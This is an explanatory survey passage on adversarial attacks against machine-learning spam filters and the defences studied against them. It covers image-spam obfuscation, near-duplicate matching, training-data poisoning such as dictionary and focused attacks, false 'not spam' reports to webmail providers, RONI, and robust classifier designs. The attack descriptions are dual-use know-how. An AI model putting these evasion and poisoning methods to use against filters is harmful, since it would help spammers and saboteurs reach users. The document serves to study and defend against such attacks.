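A filter can use optical character recognition (OCR) to turn a picture of text back into characters, then score the words as usual. Fumera and colleagues tested this with a support vector machine trained on the subject lines and bodies of ordinary messages. They used their own spam and the SpamArchive collection, with legitimate mail from Enron. In each case they trained on older mail and tested on newer. The table gives the percentage of image spam that the classifier missed when they limited false positives to 1 or 5 percent of legitimate mail.

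| Text used to classify | Own spam, 1% limit | Own spam, 5% limit | SpamArchive, 1% limit | SpamArchive, 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and body | 36.9 | 7.7 | 30.0 | 4.7 |
| Subject, body and picture | 25.3 | 3.8 | 25.0 | 2.9 |
| Picture only | 19.0 | 4.8 | 22.9 | 5.7 |

The classifier caught most of the image spam without reading the pictures, because many spammers had left recognisable sales text in the body. At the 1 percent limit, it did best when it ignored the body, probably because some bodies contained misleading words.

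The software's mistakes in reading text from the images did little harm. When the researchers typed out the text by hand instead, the results were nearly the same, and sometimes slightly worse. The software had misread some financial words that were also common in Enron employees' email, so transcribing them correctly made the spam look more legitimate.

None of the legitimate messages in the test contained a picture, so the experiment couldn't measure how often a filter using OCR would block a legitimate newsletter or advertisement. OCR was also slow, and Fumera and colleagues suggested using it only when faster tests couldn't determine whether a message was spam.

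### Distorting the text

Writing in 2006, Fumera and colleagues had not yet seen spammers try to make the pictures hard for software to read, but they expected it. COMDOM Software's *High Speed Image Part Recognition* (2007) lists the methods that spammers soon adopted: changing the fonts, adding dots and lines, colouring the text, and rotating or slanting it. CAPTCHAs, the tests that websites use to keep out automated programs, also rely on OCR's difficulty in reading distorted text.

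Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2007), in *Evading SpamAssassin with obfuscated text images*, tested how much these distortions helped. SpamAssassin adds up points from many rules and by default blocks a message that reaches 5. Its OCR plug-in added 3 points if it found a listed keyword, such as "stock", in a picture. The researchers took 1,779 image spam messages they had received between July 2006 and February 2007, replaced each picture with one of their own, and distorted it in three ways:

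- They gave the text random colours and put it on a background of randomly coloured strips.
- They shifted the letters up and down over random shapes.
- They drew lines in the background colour across the text, which broke up the letters.

The plug-in recognised every undistorted picture. At the strongest level of distortion, when people could still read the pictures, it recognised none of those with random colours or broken letters, and about 66 percent of those with shifted letters. SpamAssassin still caught between 75 and 90 percent of the messages when it also used its naive Bayes component and its network checks, such as blocklists.

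The researchers then tested the original pictures, together with 253 further messages that had more than one picture each. SpamAssassin caught the following percentages:

| Other components in use | Without OCR | With OCR |
|---|---|---|
| Neither naive Bayes nor network checks | 31.6 | 41.3 |
| Network checks | 46.2 | 51.4 |
| Naive Bayes | 70.3 | 78.4 |
| Both | 80.8 | 86.8 |

The plug-in for reading pictures recognised about a quarter of the image spam. The filter's other rules already caught most of that, so adding the plug-in raised the share of image spam caught by only 6 percentage points.

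These results may overstate how well SpamAssassin performed. Biggio and colleagues did not report false positives, and they trained naive Bayes on spam from their own mailboxes and legitimate mail from Enron, so the filter could have learned to separate messages by source instead of by whether they were spam. It is also unclear which component contributed most. In the test with artificial pictures, network checks did better than naive Bayes, although most of the messages were the same.

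A filter can also treat the distortion as evidence of spam, as SpamAssassin already did with words split by HTML. An article published by IAPR, an association of pattern recognition researchers, proposed looking for the added clutter instead of the message underneath.

### Signatures and random changes

Filters could also store hashes of known spam pictures, as they did for text, and spammers again responded by making every copy slightly different. Changing a few pixels, or file data that isn't displayed, gives the picture a new hash but leaves it looking the same.

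Wang and colleagues identified 17 kinds of random change in the spam they collected. Spammers moved or cropped the picture, added dots, coloured bars or borders, drew lines in the background, and varied the fonts. Some cut the picture into randomly shaped pieces, which were harder to recognise individually, and the email program reassembled them. Others used animated pictures, so a filter that checked only one frame might miss the sales text.

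### Matching near-duplicates

Such changes must leave the offer readable, so copies of one picture remain similar, and a filter that has identified one copy can look for the others. *The medium or the message?* (2006) proposed comparing colour histograms, which record how much of a picture each colour covers.

Wang's group at Princeton built a system with three such comparisons. One used histograms with 64 colour groups, another used very coarse greyscale versions of the pictures, and the third used the directions of their edges. Each comparison added up the differences between two pictures' measurements to get a distance.

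Suppose a spam picture is 70 percent white, 20 percent black and 10 percent blue, and the spammer covers 2 percent of it with red dots, all on the white areas. The shares of white and red each change by 0.02, so the distance between the two pictures is 0.04. To set the limit for a match, the system measures the distance from the known spam picture to each of 100,000 legitimate ones and uses the smallest. If that is 0.30, the altered copy is well within the limit and counts as a match.

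Wang and colleagues tested the system on 1,071 spam images from December 2006 to February 2007, which they had sorted into 178 batches. They gave it one image from a batch and checked whether it found the rest. They also ran it on 10 million photographs from Flickr to count false positives.

| Condition for blocking a picture | Spam images caught | Photographs blocked, of 10 million |
|---|---|---|
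| Colours match | 84.7% | 8,655 |
| Coarse grey version matches | 82.3% | 2,393 |
| Edge directions match | 81.6% | 6,360 |
| Any of the three matches | 96.1% | 17,336 |
| At least two match | 88.9% | 72 |
| All three match | 63.6% | 0 |

Requiring two matches worked well because the three comparisons rarely made the same mistake. Running all three on a new picture took less than 50 milliseconds, while an earlier computer vision method took two to three seconds to classify an email with four images.

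The false positive rate is probably too low for email. Photographs look little like advertisements, but a shop's newsletter may have the same coloured text on a plain background as a spam image. The test also left out every batch with only one image, and the system can do nothing until another method has caught the first copy. Spammers could also make their changes more effective. The two-match rule caught only 63.7 percent of the 240 images that combined a shifted position with varied fonts, font colours and line colours.

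### Judging a picture by its file

A classifier can also learn what spam images have in common, without reading the text in them or matching them to a known image. Early attempts, which Wang and colleagues review, made too many mistakes. One caught about 85 percent of image spam but wrongly blocked about 15 percent of legitimate images. Another caught about 81 percent and wrongly blocked about 1 percent.

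In *Learning Fast Classifiers for Image Spam* (2007), Dredze and colleagues concentrated on properties that a program could measure quickly, including the file's format. They reported accuracies of more than 90 percent, and up to 99 percent on some collections. Spammers distort the letters that OCR has to recover, but adding dots to a word does not change the file's format or dimensions. Images made by the same spam program are also likely to share such properties, and to differ in them from photographs.

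COMDOM Software, which was presenting its own method, objected that such a classifier learned about "envelopes, not their content". The objection is reasonable, because a spammer could save his pictures in another format without making them harder to read. Researchers kept studying such detectors after image spam declined. *A survey and experimental evaluation of image spam filtering techniques* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2011) compared several of them on public collections.

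### The turn to PDFs and other files

As image spam declined, some spammers linked to pictures stored on websites. This kept the message small but gave filters an address to check. Others moved their pictures into PDF files, which Symantec's *Spam Monthly Report, July 2007* (2007) described as image spammers trying out a new technique.

ITWeb reported that PDF spam made up between 2 and 8 percent of all spam in July 2007. It reached nearly 20 percent in early August and fell below 1 percent by the end of the month, according to figures reprinted by sccyberworld. One disadvantage of PDFs was that recipients had to open the file to see the offer, whereas their email programs displayed ordinary pictures automatically.

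Spammers also tried other attachments. SC Magazine's *Symantec says spam attachments up, image spam down* describes pictures inside Microsoft Office files, and Google's *1 billion messages not served* (2007) mentions password-protected files and an audio file that promoted a stock. None of these replaced image spam for long. By January 2008, less than 8 percent of spam had any attachment, according to Help Net Security's *Spam statistics*.

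### Why image spam declined

Anstis suggested that better filters might have caused the decline, but the evidence for this is indirect. The SpamAssassin tests show that a filter could catch most image spam from the boom, even without reading the pictures. Monthly figures for how much image spam reached inboxes would show whether filters improved in early 2007, but nobody published them.

Image spam also took more bandwidth to send. Help Net Security cites Symantec's finding that 84 percent of image spam was between 10 and 50 kilobytes, while 64 percent of all spam between November 2007 and January 2008 was between 2 and 5 kilobytes. A computer can send about seven 3.5-kilobyte messages in the time it takes to send one of 25 kilobytes. A computer in the Storm botnet sent an average of 152 messages a minute. Sending 25-kilobyte messages at that rate would take about 500 kilobits a second, a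 large part of the upload capacity of many home connections at the time. However, Wang and colleagues thought botnets gave spammers plenty of bandwidth, and the larger message size had not stopped image spam from growing in 2006.

In March 2007 the US Securities and Exchange Commission also suspended trading in 35 companies whose shares spammers had promoted. Promoters can't sell their shares while trading is suspended, so this may have hastened the fall between March and May. It can't have started the decline, because Symantec's figures had peaked in January. Spammers continued to promote shares after the suspensions, as the audio file shows.

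Message size and filtering together best explain the decline of image spam. Image messages were larger than plain text ones, so they were worth sending only while they got past filters much more often, and that advantage would have shrunk as filters adapted. eWeek's *Spam and the Housing Bust* quotes a similar explanation from Symantec, that how long a spam technique lasts generally depends on how much effort it takes to get past filters. Total spam did not fall with image spam, so spammers had evidently found other ways to send their offers.

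### Pictures and QR codes in phishing

Text in pictures is still common in phishing, and was the most common technique in the French emails that Dalmiere and colleagues inspected. Such pictures should be easier to read than the share promotions of 2007. Fumera's and Biggio's groups pointed out that a phishing email has to look as if it came from a reputable organisation, so the sender can't distort the text much.

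Phishers also put links in QR codes, square patterns that usually store a web address for a phone's camera to read. The email's text then contains no address for a filter to check, and the victim opens the site on a phone, which may lack the protection of an employer's network. But QR codes must follow a standard format for phones to read them, so a filter that looks for these patterns can decode the address too.

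## Corrupting a filter through the mail it learns from

When spammers use odd spellings, good words or pictures, a filter can often catch up by training on the new mail. Retraining was the only effective defence that Lowd and Meek found against good words. But spammers write much of the mail that a filter retrains on, so they can also poison what it learns.

How a spammer gets his messages into the training data depends on how the filter retrains. Nelson and colleagues consider three methods in their 2008 study of SpamBayes. If the filter trains on all incoming mail, it will train on anything he sends. If it trains on messages that users have labelled, users will correctly label his messages as spam, and the filter will train on them as spam. If it trains only on its own mistakes, he has to write messages that the current filter misclassifies, which may also be possible.

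When a filter learns that a message is spam, it raises the spam score of the words in it. A spammer whose messages all end up labelled as spam will struggle to lower the score of "mortgage", but he can easily raise the score of an ordinary word like "Tuesday" by including it in his messages. The filter then blocks legitimate mail, which helps him if users lose so many messages that they switch the filter off. Nelson and colleagues also describe a different attacker, a company that wants to stop its rivals' bids for a contract from arriving.

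### Common words in every spam

Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, tested what would happen if spammers put everyday words in all their mail and users trained their filters on it. They took the words from a list of the 1,000 most common English words, compiled for learners. Of these, 982 occurred in the Ling-Spam collection, where they made up 43 percent of the text. The researchers added two random words from the list to the subject of each spam message in the collection and 100 to its body, in both the training and the test sets.

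They tested naive Bayes with all its words and with only the most informative ones. The table gives each filter's precision (the share of blocked mail that was spam) and the approximate number of legitimate messages, out of 2,412, that this implies it blocked.

| Words used by the filter | Precision before | Precision after | Ham blocked before | Ham blocked after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 84.7% | 67.1% | 87 | 235 |
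| Most informative | 94.5% | 84.5% | 28 | 88 |

Both filters caught 99.6 percent of the spam before the attack and all of it afterwards. The added words therefore made the spammers' own mail harder to deliver, and the spammers could gain only if users gave up on filtering.

For this reason Stern and colleagues doubted that the attack would work outside the laboratory. All of the most active spammers would have to take part, and each would be tempted to drop out, because anyone who left out the common words would get more mail through than his competitors. A filter that had already learned from a lot of clean mail would also change slowly. They concluded that the attack was not an immediate danger. Six months later, a slide on SpamAssassin's website (2004) listed it as an attack "that does work" if users train their filters on the spam.

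As a defence, Stern and colleagues proposed giving less weight to words in a person's mail that a stranger could guess, such as "school". The filter would move the scores of these words towards the neutral value of 0.5 and leave unchanged the scores of words that are hard to guess, such as the names of the person's friends. This should also make it harder to evade the filter by adding common good words, but the filter would lose any useful evidence those words provide.

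### Diluting the evidence with one-word messages

In 2006, Graham-Cumming tried to make spam words look less suspicious to a filter, even though it learned all his messages as spam. In naive Bayes, a word's weight depends on the share of spam messages that contain it. If "mortgage" occurs in 300 of 1,000 spam messages, its share is 0.30. Another 1,000 spam messages without the word halve the share to 0.15, which lowers the word's weight by ln 2, or about 0.69. A spammer could therefore weaken all the spam words at once by sending many messages that contain none of them.

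Graham-Cumming trained a naive Bayes filter on the SpamAssassin corpus and ran it on 10,075 messages of his own, 3,417 of them spam. The filter retrained itself on every message, using its own classification as the correct label. He inserted extra messages among the real ones, each with a single random eight-letter word, such as "HLAHEJGE", as its body. He gave them headers from real spam so that the filter would always classify them as spam.

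The filter caught 99.80 percent of the real spam without these messages. When he sent 100 extra messages for each real spam, or 341,700 in total, 101 of the 3,417 real spam messages got through. The attack also stopped the filter from marking one legitimate message as spam.

Each delivered spam had required about 3,400 extra messages. At this ratio, a spammer attacking a large provider would have to send its users 100 times as much mail as all other spammers combined. Graham-Cumming considered the attack impractical. He also noted that a filter could defeat it by deleting rarely seen words or by no longer training on its own classifications.

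### A dictionary in every message

Nelson and colleagues found an attack that needed far fewer messages. They imagined an organisation that filters all its users' mail with one copy of SpamBayes and retrains it periodically, such as weekly, on everything they receive. The attacker can write anything in the body of a message but cannot choose its headers, and the filter always learns his messages as spam. The researchers added this last condition to limit the attacker, and noted that he could do more if some of his messages were labelled as ham.

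In a dictionary attack, he fills each message with as many words as possible that might occur in legitimate mail. To show why more words are better, Nelson and colleagues consider an attacker who sends one message and wants the next legitimate message to get the highest possible spam score. He may have only a rough idea of which words it will contain. Their argument relies on two properties of SpamBayes:

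- The filter calculates each word's score from that word's own counts. Adding "Tuesday" to the attack message raises the score of "Tuesday" and leaves the scores of all other words unchanged.
- Raising the score of one word in a message never lowers the score of the message.

Adding a word therefore helps the attacker if it occurs in the next legitimate message, and makes no difference if it doesn't. An attacker who knows nothing about that message does best to include every possible word, which a dictionary comes close to doing. He can get the same result with only the message's own words if he knows exactly what it will say. Nelson and colleagues set no limit on length in this argument, and left open which words he should choose if he can send only a certain number.

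Suppose the filter has learned from 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham messages, and a word occurs in 1 of the spam messages and 20 of the ham. Before smoothing, its score is its frequency in spam divided by the sum of its frequencies in spam and ham:

(1/5,000) / (1/5,000 + 20/5,000) = 0.05

The attacker now sends 101 messages that contain the word, which make up 1 percent of the enlarged training set. The word occurs in 102 of 5,101 spam messages, and its score becomes

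(102/5,101) / (102/5,101 + 20/5,000) = 0.83

A word that was good evidence of ham is now good evidence of spam. Twenty attack messages would have been enough to make it neutral. The attack affects very common words much less. If a word occurs in 500 of the spam messages and 2,000 of the ham, the same 101 attack messages raise its score only from 0.20 to 0.23.

The attack therefore does most damage to rare words, which include much of the vocabulary that distinguishes one person's mail from another's. Graham had argued that spammers could not exploit such words because they could not find out what the words were. In a dictionary attack, the spammer doesn't need to know which words matter to whom, because he sends every word on his list. Only names and jargon missing from the list would be unaffected.

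Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on sets of 10,000 messages from the TREC 2005 collection, half of them spam. They compared three word lists:

- The first stood for every possible word. It quickly caused the filter to classify all ham as spam.
- The second contained the 90,000 most frequent words in Usenet discussions. With 101 attack messages, or 1 percent of the training set, the filter misclassified 36 percent of ham.
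- The third was an English spelling dictionary of 98,568 words. It did less damage than the Usenet list because it lacked slang and common misspellings.

A filter that misclassifies more than a third of legitimate mail is useless, but the figure of 1 percent understates the size of the attack. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that when attack messages made up 2 percent of the training set, the Usenet version contained 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail, and the dictionary version 7 times as many. Each attack message had at least 90,000 tokens, which implies that the average original message had fewer than 300. Even at six characters per word, including the space, 90,000 words take up more than half a megabyte, over 100 times the size of most spam at the time.

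Messages of that size are expensive to send and easy to notice. In *interesting paper*, a message to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason (2008) suggested limiting the number of tokens the filter learns from any one message. A limit of 1,000 would not have affected most ordinary messages, but it would have forced the attacker to spread his 90,000 words over 90 messages. To have each word learned 101 times, he would then have needed about 9,000 messages instead of 101. These would have made up almost half of the enlarged training set.

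### Blocking one particular message

In a focused attack, the attacker wants the filter to block one particular message. A company seeking a contract could send the customer spam containing the names of competitors, their products and their employees. Once the customer's filter has learned these as spam words, it may block a competitor's bid. Bids often follow a common template, which makes their other words easier to guess. The attack resembles one described in a 2004 post on Princeton's CITP blog, in which a spammer teaches filters to block a chosen word.

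Nelson and colleagues trained SpamBayes on 5,000 messages, half of them spam, and chose 20 legitimate messages as targets. They assumed that the attacker could guess each word of a target with a certain probability, and they gave the attack messages headers from real spam. When the attacker sent several hundred messages and guessed 30 percent of the words, the filter marked 60 percent of the targets as spam or "unsure". A user who rarely checks the unsure folder could miss the messages sent there too. When the attacker sent 100 messages and guessed half the words, the filter misclassified 32 percent of the targets.

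The attacker does not need to know the whole message because wrong guesses do little to weaken the attack. A word he leaves out becomes slightly less suspicious, since the total number of spam messages has grown while the number containing that word has not. If the word from the earlier example were missing from the 101 attack messages, its score would fall only from 0.048 to 0.047. The score of a word he guesses correctly can rise by far more.

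The results show that the attack can work, but 20 targets are too few to give reliable percentages. The attacker also has to know roughly what the target message will say and get his own mail into the training set before that message arrives. A business rival could plausibly do this, but a spammer with millions of recipients would have little use for the attack.

### Rejecting messages that do harm

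Nelson and colleagues also tested two defences. The first, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), measures how much harm a message does before the filter learns from it. It works as follows:

1. Draw 20 messages at random from the existing training mail, and another 50 to use as a test.
2. Train one small filter on the 20 messages, and another on the same 20 plus the new message.
3. Count how many more of the 50 test messages the second filter misclassifies.
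4. Repeat this with five different samples, and discard the new message if it causes too many extra mistakes on average.

The researchers tried this on 120 ordinary spam messages and on seven versions of the dictionary attack, 15 times each. Every dictionary message reduced the number of correctly classified ham messages by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam reduced it by more than 4.4. A limit between these values caught every dictionary message without rejecting any ordinary spam.

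RONI detects dictionary attacks because they affect nearly all mail. A 90,000-word message raises the scores of most words in the test messages, and its effect is especially large when the filter has only 20 other messages to learn from. The small training set probably also explains why ordinary spam could do so much harm.

The defence could not distinguish focused attacks from ordinary spam. A focused attack is aimed at a message that has not arrived yet, so it cannot be among the 50 test messages. If the attack consists mainly of a competitor's name and product names, few of the test messages will contain them, and the attack will appear harmless.

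Nelson and colleagues described the experiment as small and preliminary. RONI would require a lot of computing, because the operator has to train and test extra filters for every message he might add. It also assumes that the existing training mail is mostly clean, since the small filters learn from that mail. Despite these limits, Mason thought RONI might be worth adding to SpamBayes.

### Moving the thresholds

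The second defence leaves the attack messages in the training data and changes the thresholds between ham, "unsure" and spam, which are normally 0.15 and 0.9. A dictionary attack raises ham scores, but it tends to raise spam scores too. If spam still scores higher than ham, higher thresholds could separate them again.

To find the new thresholds, the researchers trained the filter on half of the training mail and used it to score the other half. For any possible threshold t, they counted the spam messages that scored below it and the ham messages that scored above it, and calculated

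g(t) = spam below t / (spam below t + ham above t)

The value g is the share of misplaced messages that are spam. It is near 0 when t is low, because little spam scores below t, and near 1 when t is high. One version set the lower threshold where g was 0.05 and the upper one where g was 0.95. At the upper threshold, there would be 19 spam messages below it for every ham message above it.

With these thresholds, the filter never classified ham as spam and labelled only a moderate amount of it "unsure". But even when attack messages made up just 1 percent of the training mail, the filter labelled almost all the spam "unsure", so users would still have had to sort through it.

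The defence would have worked if the attack had raised every score equally, because the messages would have kept their order. But spam that already scores close to 1 can hardly rise further, while ham can rise a long way. Some ham probably ended up among the highest-scoring spam. To keep that ham below the upper threshold, the filter had to set the threshold so high that most of the spam fell below it too.

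### False reports in webmail

There is little evidence that spammers ever used dictionary attacks. Mason, who had helped write the 2004 report on common words, wrote in 2008 that he had not seen spammers use them in the four years since. He could have missed some, but his account is believable because a spammer who poisons a filter this way pays for the mailing himself and shares the benefit with all his competitors.

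A spammer gains far more by getting his own mail labelled as ham. Nelson and colleagues had assumed their attacker could not do this, but webmail providers made it possible by letting users report that a blocked message was not spam. A spammer can open accounts with the provider, send spam to them, and report it as legitimate.

In June 2010 Microsoft sued a group of alleged spammers for doing this to Hotmail. Writing for Microsoft in *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams*, Scarrow (2010) says the company alleged that the defendants opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark spam as legitimate by hand. According to MediaPost's *Microsoft Sues Alleged Spammer For Circumventing Filters*, Microsoft alleged in its complaint that they moved up to 200,000 messages a day out of junk folders. An associate then allegedly contacted Microsoft and cited the resulting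 statistics as proof that users wanted the mail, and Microsoft unblocked it. These are only Microsoft's claims, but the company had little reason to invent a story in which its own staff were deceived.

Spammers also used bots to control hijacked webmail accounts and vote "not spam" on their own messages. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) reported this in *Spam or ham?*, a study of four months of user reports from a large webmail provider. The false votes let the spammers' computers send for longer before the provider blocked their addresses. The researchers developed a method that clustered accounts to find the ones voting for spammers. It identified 1.1 million accounts that had probably been hijacked, with a false positive rate of 0.17 percent. The paper's summary does not give the amount of spam that reached inboxes because of these accounts.

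Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reports that some of the most advanced spammer groups also tried this on Gmail, regularly reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam" to mislead its filter. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not say whether any of them worked, and a company has good reason not to publish that. His account does show that experienced spammers still thought the attack was worth trying against one of the largest email providers.

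Providers can make false reports less effective by limiting how much any one person's reports affect the filter. Bursztein recommends capping the number of examples from each user, or giving each user's reports less weight as they send more. A spammer with a million accounts can get around such a cap. *Trusting spam reporters* (2008) proposes weighting each person's reports by how reliable their earlier ones have been, so a new account would gain influence only after sending reliable reports, though a hijacked account might already have that influence.

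A provider can also choose which users to ask, as in the patent *Feedback loop for spam prevention*, which describes a service that selects users and asks them to vote on particular messages, including some that its filter has labelled as spam. Suppose a spam message lands in the junk folders of 10,000 accounts, 100 of which the spammer controls. Few real users will bother to move it out, so if the provider relies on voluntary reports, the spammer's 100 votes may be almost the only ones. If the provider instead asks 200 recipients at random, only about two of them will be the spammer's accounts.

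Defences against false reports also help with users' honest mistakes. *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback* (2008) found that these mistakes could harm filters too. The TREC tests had mostly given filters accurate labels, but real users often mislabel mail or contradict one another.

Bursztein's other two recommendations apply after training. A provider can run the new classifier alongside the old one on the same mail and investigate if their results differ too much. It can also keep a carefully checked collection of attacks and normal messages, and refuse to release any classifier that gets them wrong. This second check is similar to RONI, but it tests the whole retrained filter at once instead of each new message, so it needs much less computation. It has the same weakness against a focused attack, because the collection is unlikely to contain the message the attacker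 wants to block.

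## Filters designed to withstand an opponent

Even a filter trained on clean mail can fail when a spammer disguises his messages. The 2004 adversary-aware classifier was designed to predict the disguise, so it could fail if he chose a different one. Later researchers looked for filters that would lose little accuracy whichever disguise he chose. Some changed how a filter learns its weights, some divided each message into parts, and others combined several classifiers or picked one at random.

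### Training against the worst deletion

A spammer who misspells "mortgage" in effect deletes a word that the filter would have counted. *Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) describes a filter trained on the assumption that an opponent would delete the K most useful words from every message.

They started from the support vector machine, which chooses its weights to minimise

½ × the sum of wⱼ² + C × the sum of the losses on all training messages

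loss = max(0, 1 − y × s)

Here s is a message's score relative to the threshold, y is 1 for spam and −1 for ham, and C sets how much the losses count compared with the size of the weights. Globerson and Roweis replaced the loss with

worst-case loss = max(0, 1 − y × s + d)

where d is the total contribution of the K words that do most to support the correct verdict. Each word contributes separately to the score, so these are easy to find for any given weights.

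Suppose a spam contains "mortgage" and "rates", the threshold is 1.5, and K is 1. Two filters give the message the same score:

| | Uneven weights | Even weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of "mortgage" | 3 | 2 |
| Weight of "rates" | 1 | 2 |
| Score of spam with both words | 4 | 4 |
| Score of the same spam without "mortgage" | 1 | 2 |
| Score of ham with only "rates" | 1 | 2 |

The ordinary loss is zero for both filters, because the spam scores 2.5 above the threshold. The worst-case loss is 1 − 2.5 + 3 = 1.5 with uneven weights and 1 − 2.5 + 2 = 0.5 with even ones, so training now favours the even weights. The spammer can get past the first filter by disguising one word, but he has to disguise both to get past the second. However, the second filter also blocks a legitimate message that mentions only "rates", as the last row shows.

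Globerson and Roweis compared their filter with an ordinary support vector machine on a public collection of 4,601 emails, described by 57 terms, and on 5,000 emails from one researcher's mailbox, described by 185 terms. They trained each filter on only 50 messages and deleted up to 50 terms from the test messages. On the public collection, their filter made fewer mistakes even when no terms were deleted. They suggested that the ordinary filter had fitted its few training messages too closely, in which case a larger training set might remove this advantage. On the private mail, their filter did better until about 20 terms were deleted. Beyond that, both filters made about as many mistakes as a filter that called every message ham.

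The attacker in these tests was weak. As in their earlier test on handwritten digits, the researchers deleted features at random and chose K using examples with the same number of deletions. A spammer would pick the words that mattered most, and the filter's designer wouldn't know how many. The method also required a lot of computation. The number of variables grows with the number of messages times the number of words, and Globerson and Roweis considered it feasible for about a thousand of each. Lowd and Meek's Hotmail filters had used far more of both.

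### Spreading the weight over more words

Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, proposed cheaper ways to even out the weights. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010), in *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments*, describe and re-test one of them, called averaging. The designer trains L linear filters on the same messages, each with a different random subset of the words, and gives each word its average weight:

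wᵢ = (1/L) × the sum of word i's weights in the L filters

A filter that cannot use the word "mortgage" has to rely more on words like "rates", so averaging several such filters tends to reduce the strongest weights and raise weaker ones. The result is still a single linear filter, which takes no longer to run than any other linear filter.

Kolcz and Teo measured evenness by the k strongest words' share of the total weight, ignoring plus and minus signs. Biggio and colleagues turned this into one number, E, which is 0 if a single word has all the weight and 1 if all words have equal weight. In the example above, E is 0.5 for the uneven weights and 1 for the even ones.

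Biggio and colleagues trained filters on the first 20,000 messages of the TREC 2007 collection and tested them on the next 20,000. They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve up to a false positive rate of 10 percent. Without an attack, logistic regression reached 99.4 percent of the maximum area and a support vector machine 99.3 percent, and averaging changed these figures by at most 0.2 percentage points.

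They then simulated an attacker who adapted to the defence. He knew the averaged filter's final weights and changed the most useful words in each spam. Averaging at least ten filters made logistic regression slightly more resistant, but averaging never helped the support vector machine. Bagging, which trains each filter on a random draw of messages instead of words, helped both.

The attacker's knowledge of the filter's weights mattered far more. An attacker who knew them exactly could reduce logistic regression, with or without averaging, to 80 percent of the maximum area by changing fewer than 20 words. An attacker with a rough idea of the weights needed to change more than 60, and one who chose words at random needed to change more than 400.

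Lowd and Meek had also made their maximum entropy filter harder to fool by penalising large weights more strongly. *Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks* later argued that the best penalty depends on the kind of attack. If a spammer can change only K words, he can lower the score by at most K times the largest weight, so it makes sense to penalise the largest weight directly. A different penalty may work better against a spammer who can make small changes to many features.

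### Judging the parts of a message separately

Good words work because a linear filter adds them to the same total as the sales pitch. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, divided each message into parts and had the filter classify it as spam if any part was spam. The probability that a message is ham is then

P(ham | message) = P(ham | part 1) × P(ham | part 2) × …

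Suppose a sales pitch has a spam probability of 0.95 and the innocent text added to it has a spam probability of 0.02. The whole message gets 1 − 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.951, so the added text barely changes the probability. If a filter multiplied the odds of the two parts, as naive Bayes does when spam and ham are equally common, the message's spam probability would fall to 0.28.

Training needs only the label of the whole message. The program adjusts the weights of a logistic regression until the combined probabilities best fit those labels. The hard part is separating the pitch from the padding, and Jorgensen and colleagues tried four ways:

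- Split-half cuts the message in the middle.
- Split-term sorts the words into spammy, neutral and innocent groups, according to how often each occurs in spam and ham.
- Split-projection compares the message with an average spam and an average ham, and keeps the component that lies in the direction of each.
- Split-subtraction subtracts each of the two averages from the message.

They divided 36,674 messages from the TREC 2006 collection into 11 periods, then trained the filters on each period and tested them on the next. The filters used 500 words. The attacker altered only half of the spam, adding words chosen at random from a list of the 1,000 best good words in the whole collection. The table shows the percentage of all spam caught with the threshold set so that 90 percent of blocked mail was spam.

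| Filter | No added words | 500 added words |
|---|---|---|
| Split-term | 96.3 | 92.7 |
| Split-half | 97.2 | 67.3 |
| Split-projection | 93.8 | 60.7 |
| Logistic regression, undivided | 98.6 | 56.7 |
| Split-subtraction | 97.4 | 56.5 |
| Support vector machine | 98.4 | 53.1 |
| Naive Bayes | 98.4 | 50.0 |

Half the spam was unaltered, so a figure of 50 percent suggests that naive Bayes missed almost every message with added words. Only about a tenth of the added words were among the 500 that the filters used, so about 50 words caused these misses.

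Split-term was the only method that performed well under attack, but it was less accurate on ordinary mail than it appears in the table. Without an attack, it put 5.4 percent of spam and ham pairs in the wrong order, compared with 1.9 percent for undivided logistic regression. With 500 added words, split-term's error rate rose to 6.7 percent and logistic regression's to 29.8 percent. Most users would also reject a threshold at which one in ten blocked messages is legitimate.

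A simpler defence would be to ignore good words. Jorgensen and colleagues tried this by discarding the neutral and innocent groups. The added words then had no effect, but the filter never caught more than 75.7 percent of the spam. Good words evidently help a filter recognise legitimate mail, even though spammers can exploit them.

### Attacks on the divided message

Zhou, Jorgensen and Inge warn in *Countering Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* that the method of dividing a message must not give spammers a new way to evade the filter. Split-half is vulnerable because a spammer can add enough good words to outweigh the sales pitch in both halves, or scatter them through the text. When Jorgensen and colleagues put three good words before and after every six words of the original message, the share of spam that split-half caught fell from 67.3 to 50.6 percent.

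Scattering does not affect split-term, because it ignores word position. In a harsher test, the attacker knew which words the filter used and added all the good ones to every spam. Split-term still caught 74.3 percent of the spam, while undivided logistic regression caught 5.7 percent. But more than a fifth of the mail that split-term blocked was now legitimate, and the researchers considered every filter defeated for practical purposes.

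They did not test the most obvious way to defeat split-term, which is to disguise the spammy words or replace them with synonyms. The spammy group would then be nearly empty, and the filter would have little to detect. Split-term therefore protects against added words but leaves the older problem of disguised words to some other part of the filter.

Jorgensen and colleagues also tested good words against the compression filter that had won the 2005 TREC track. It did fairly well at first only because it read the first 2,500 bytes of each message, and the good words were added at the end. When it read 10,000 bytes, it caught 62.7 percent of the spam, again with half of the spam altered, and still made almost no false positives.

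### Several classifiers instead of one

Biggio and colleagues pointed out in 2010 that there was no clear evidence that an ensemble, a group of classifiers that decide together, is harder to evade than a single classifier. Designers had often assumed that it must be, because the attacker has to fool more than one classifier. The paper also pointed to some evidence against this assumption. In one study of systems that check several physical traits, such as face and fingerprint, an impostor could get through by faking just one.

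Whether the assumption holds depends on how the ensemble combines its results. If it averages the weights of linear filters, the result is a single linear filter, and Lowd and Meek's search for good words works on it as before. If it blocks a message when any member classifies it as spam, the attacker does have to evade every member. Biggio's group had found some evidence in 2009 that such an ensemble can be harder to evade. However, the members' false positives also add up, so ten filters that each block a different 0.1 percent of ham would together block 1 percent.

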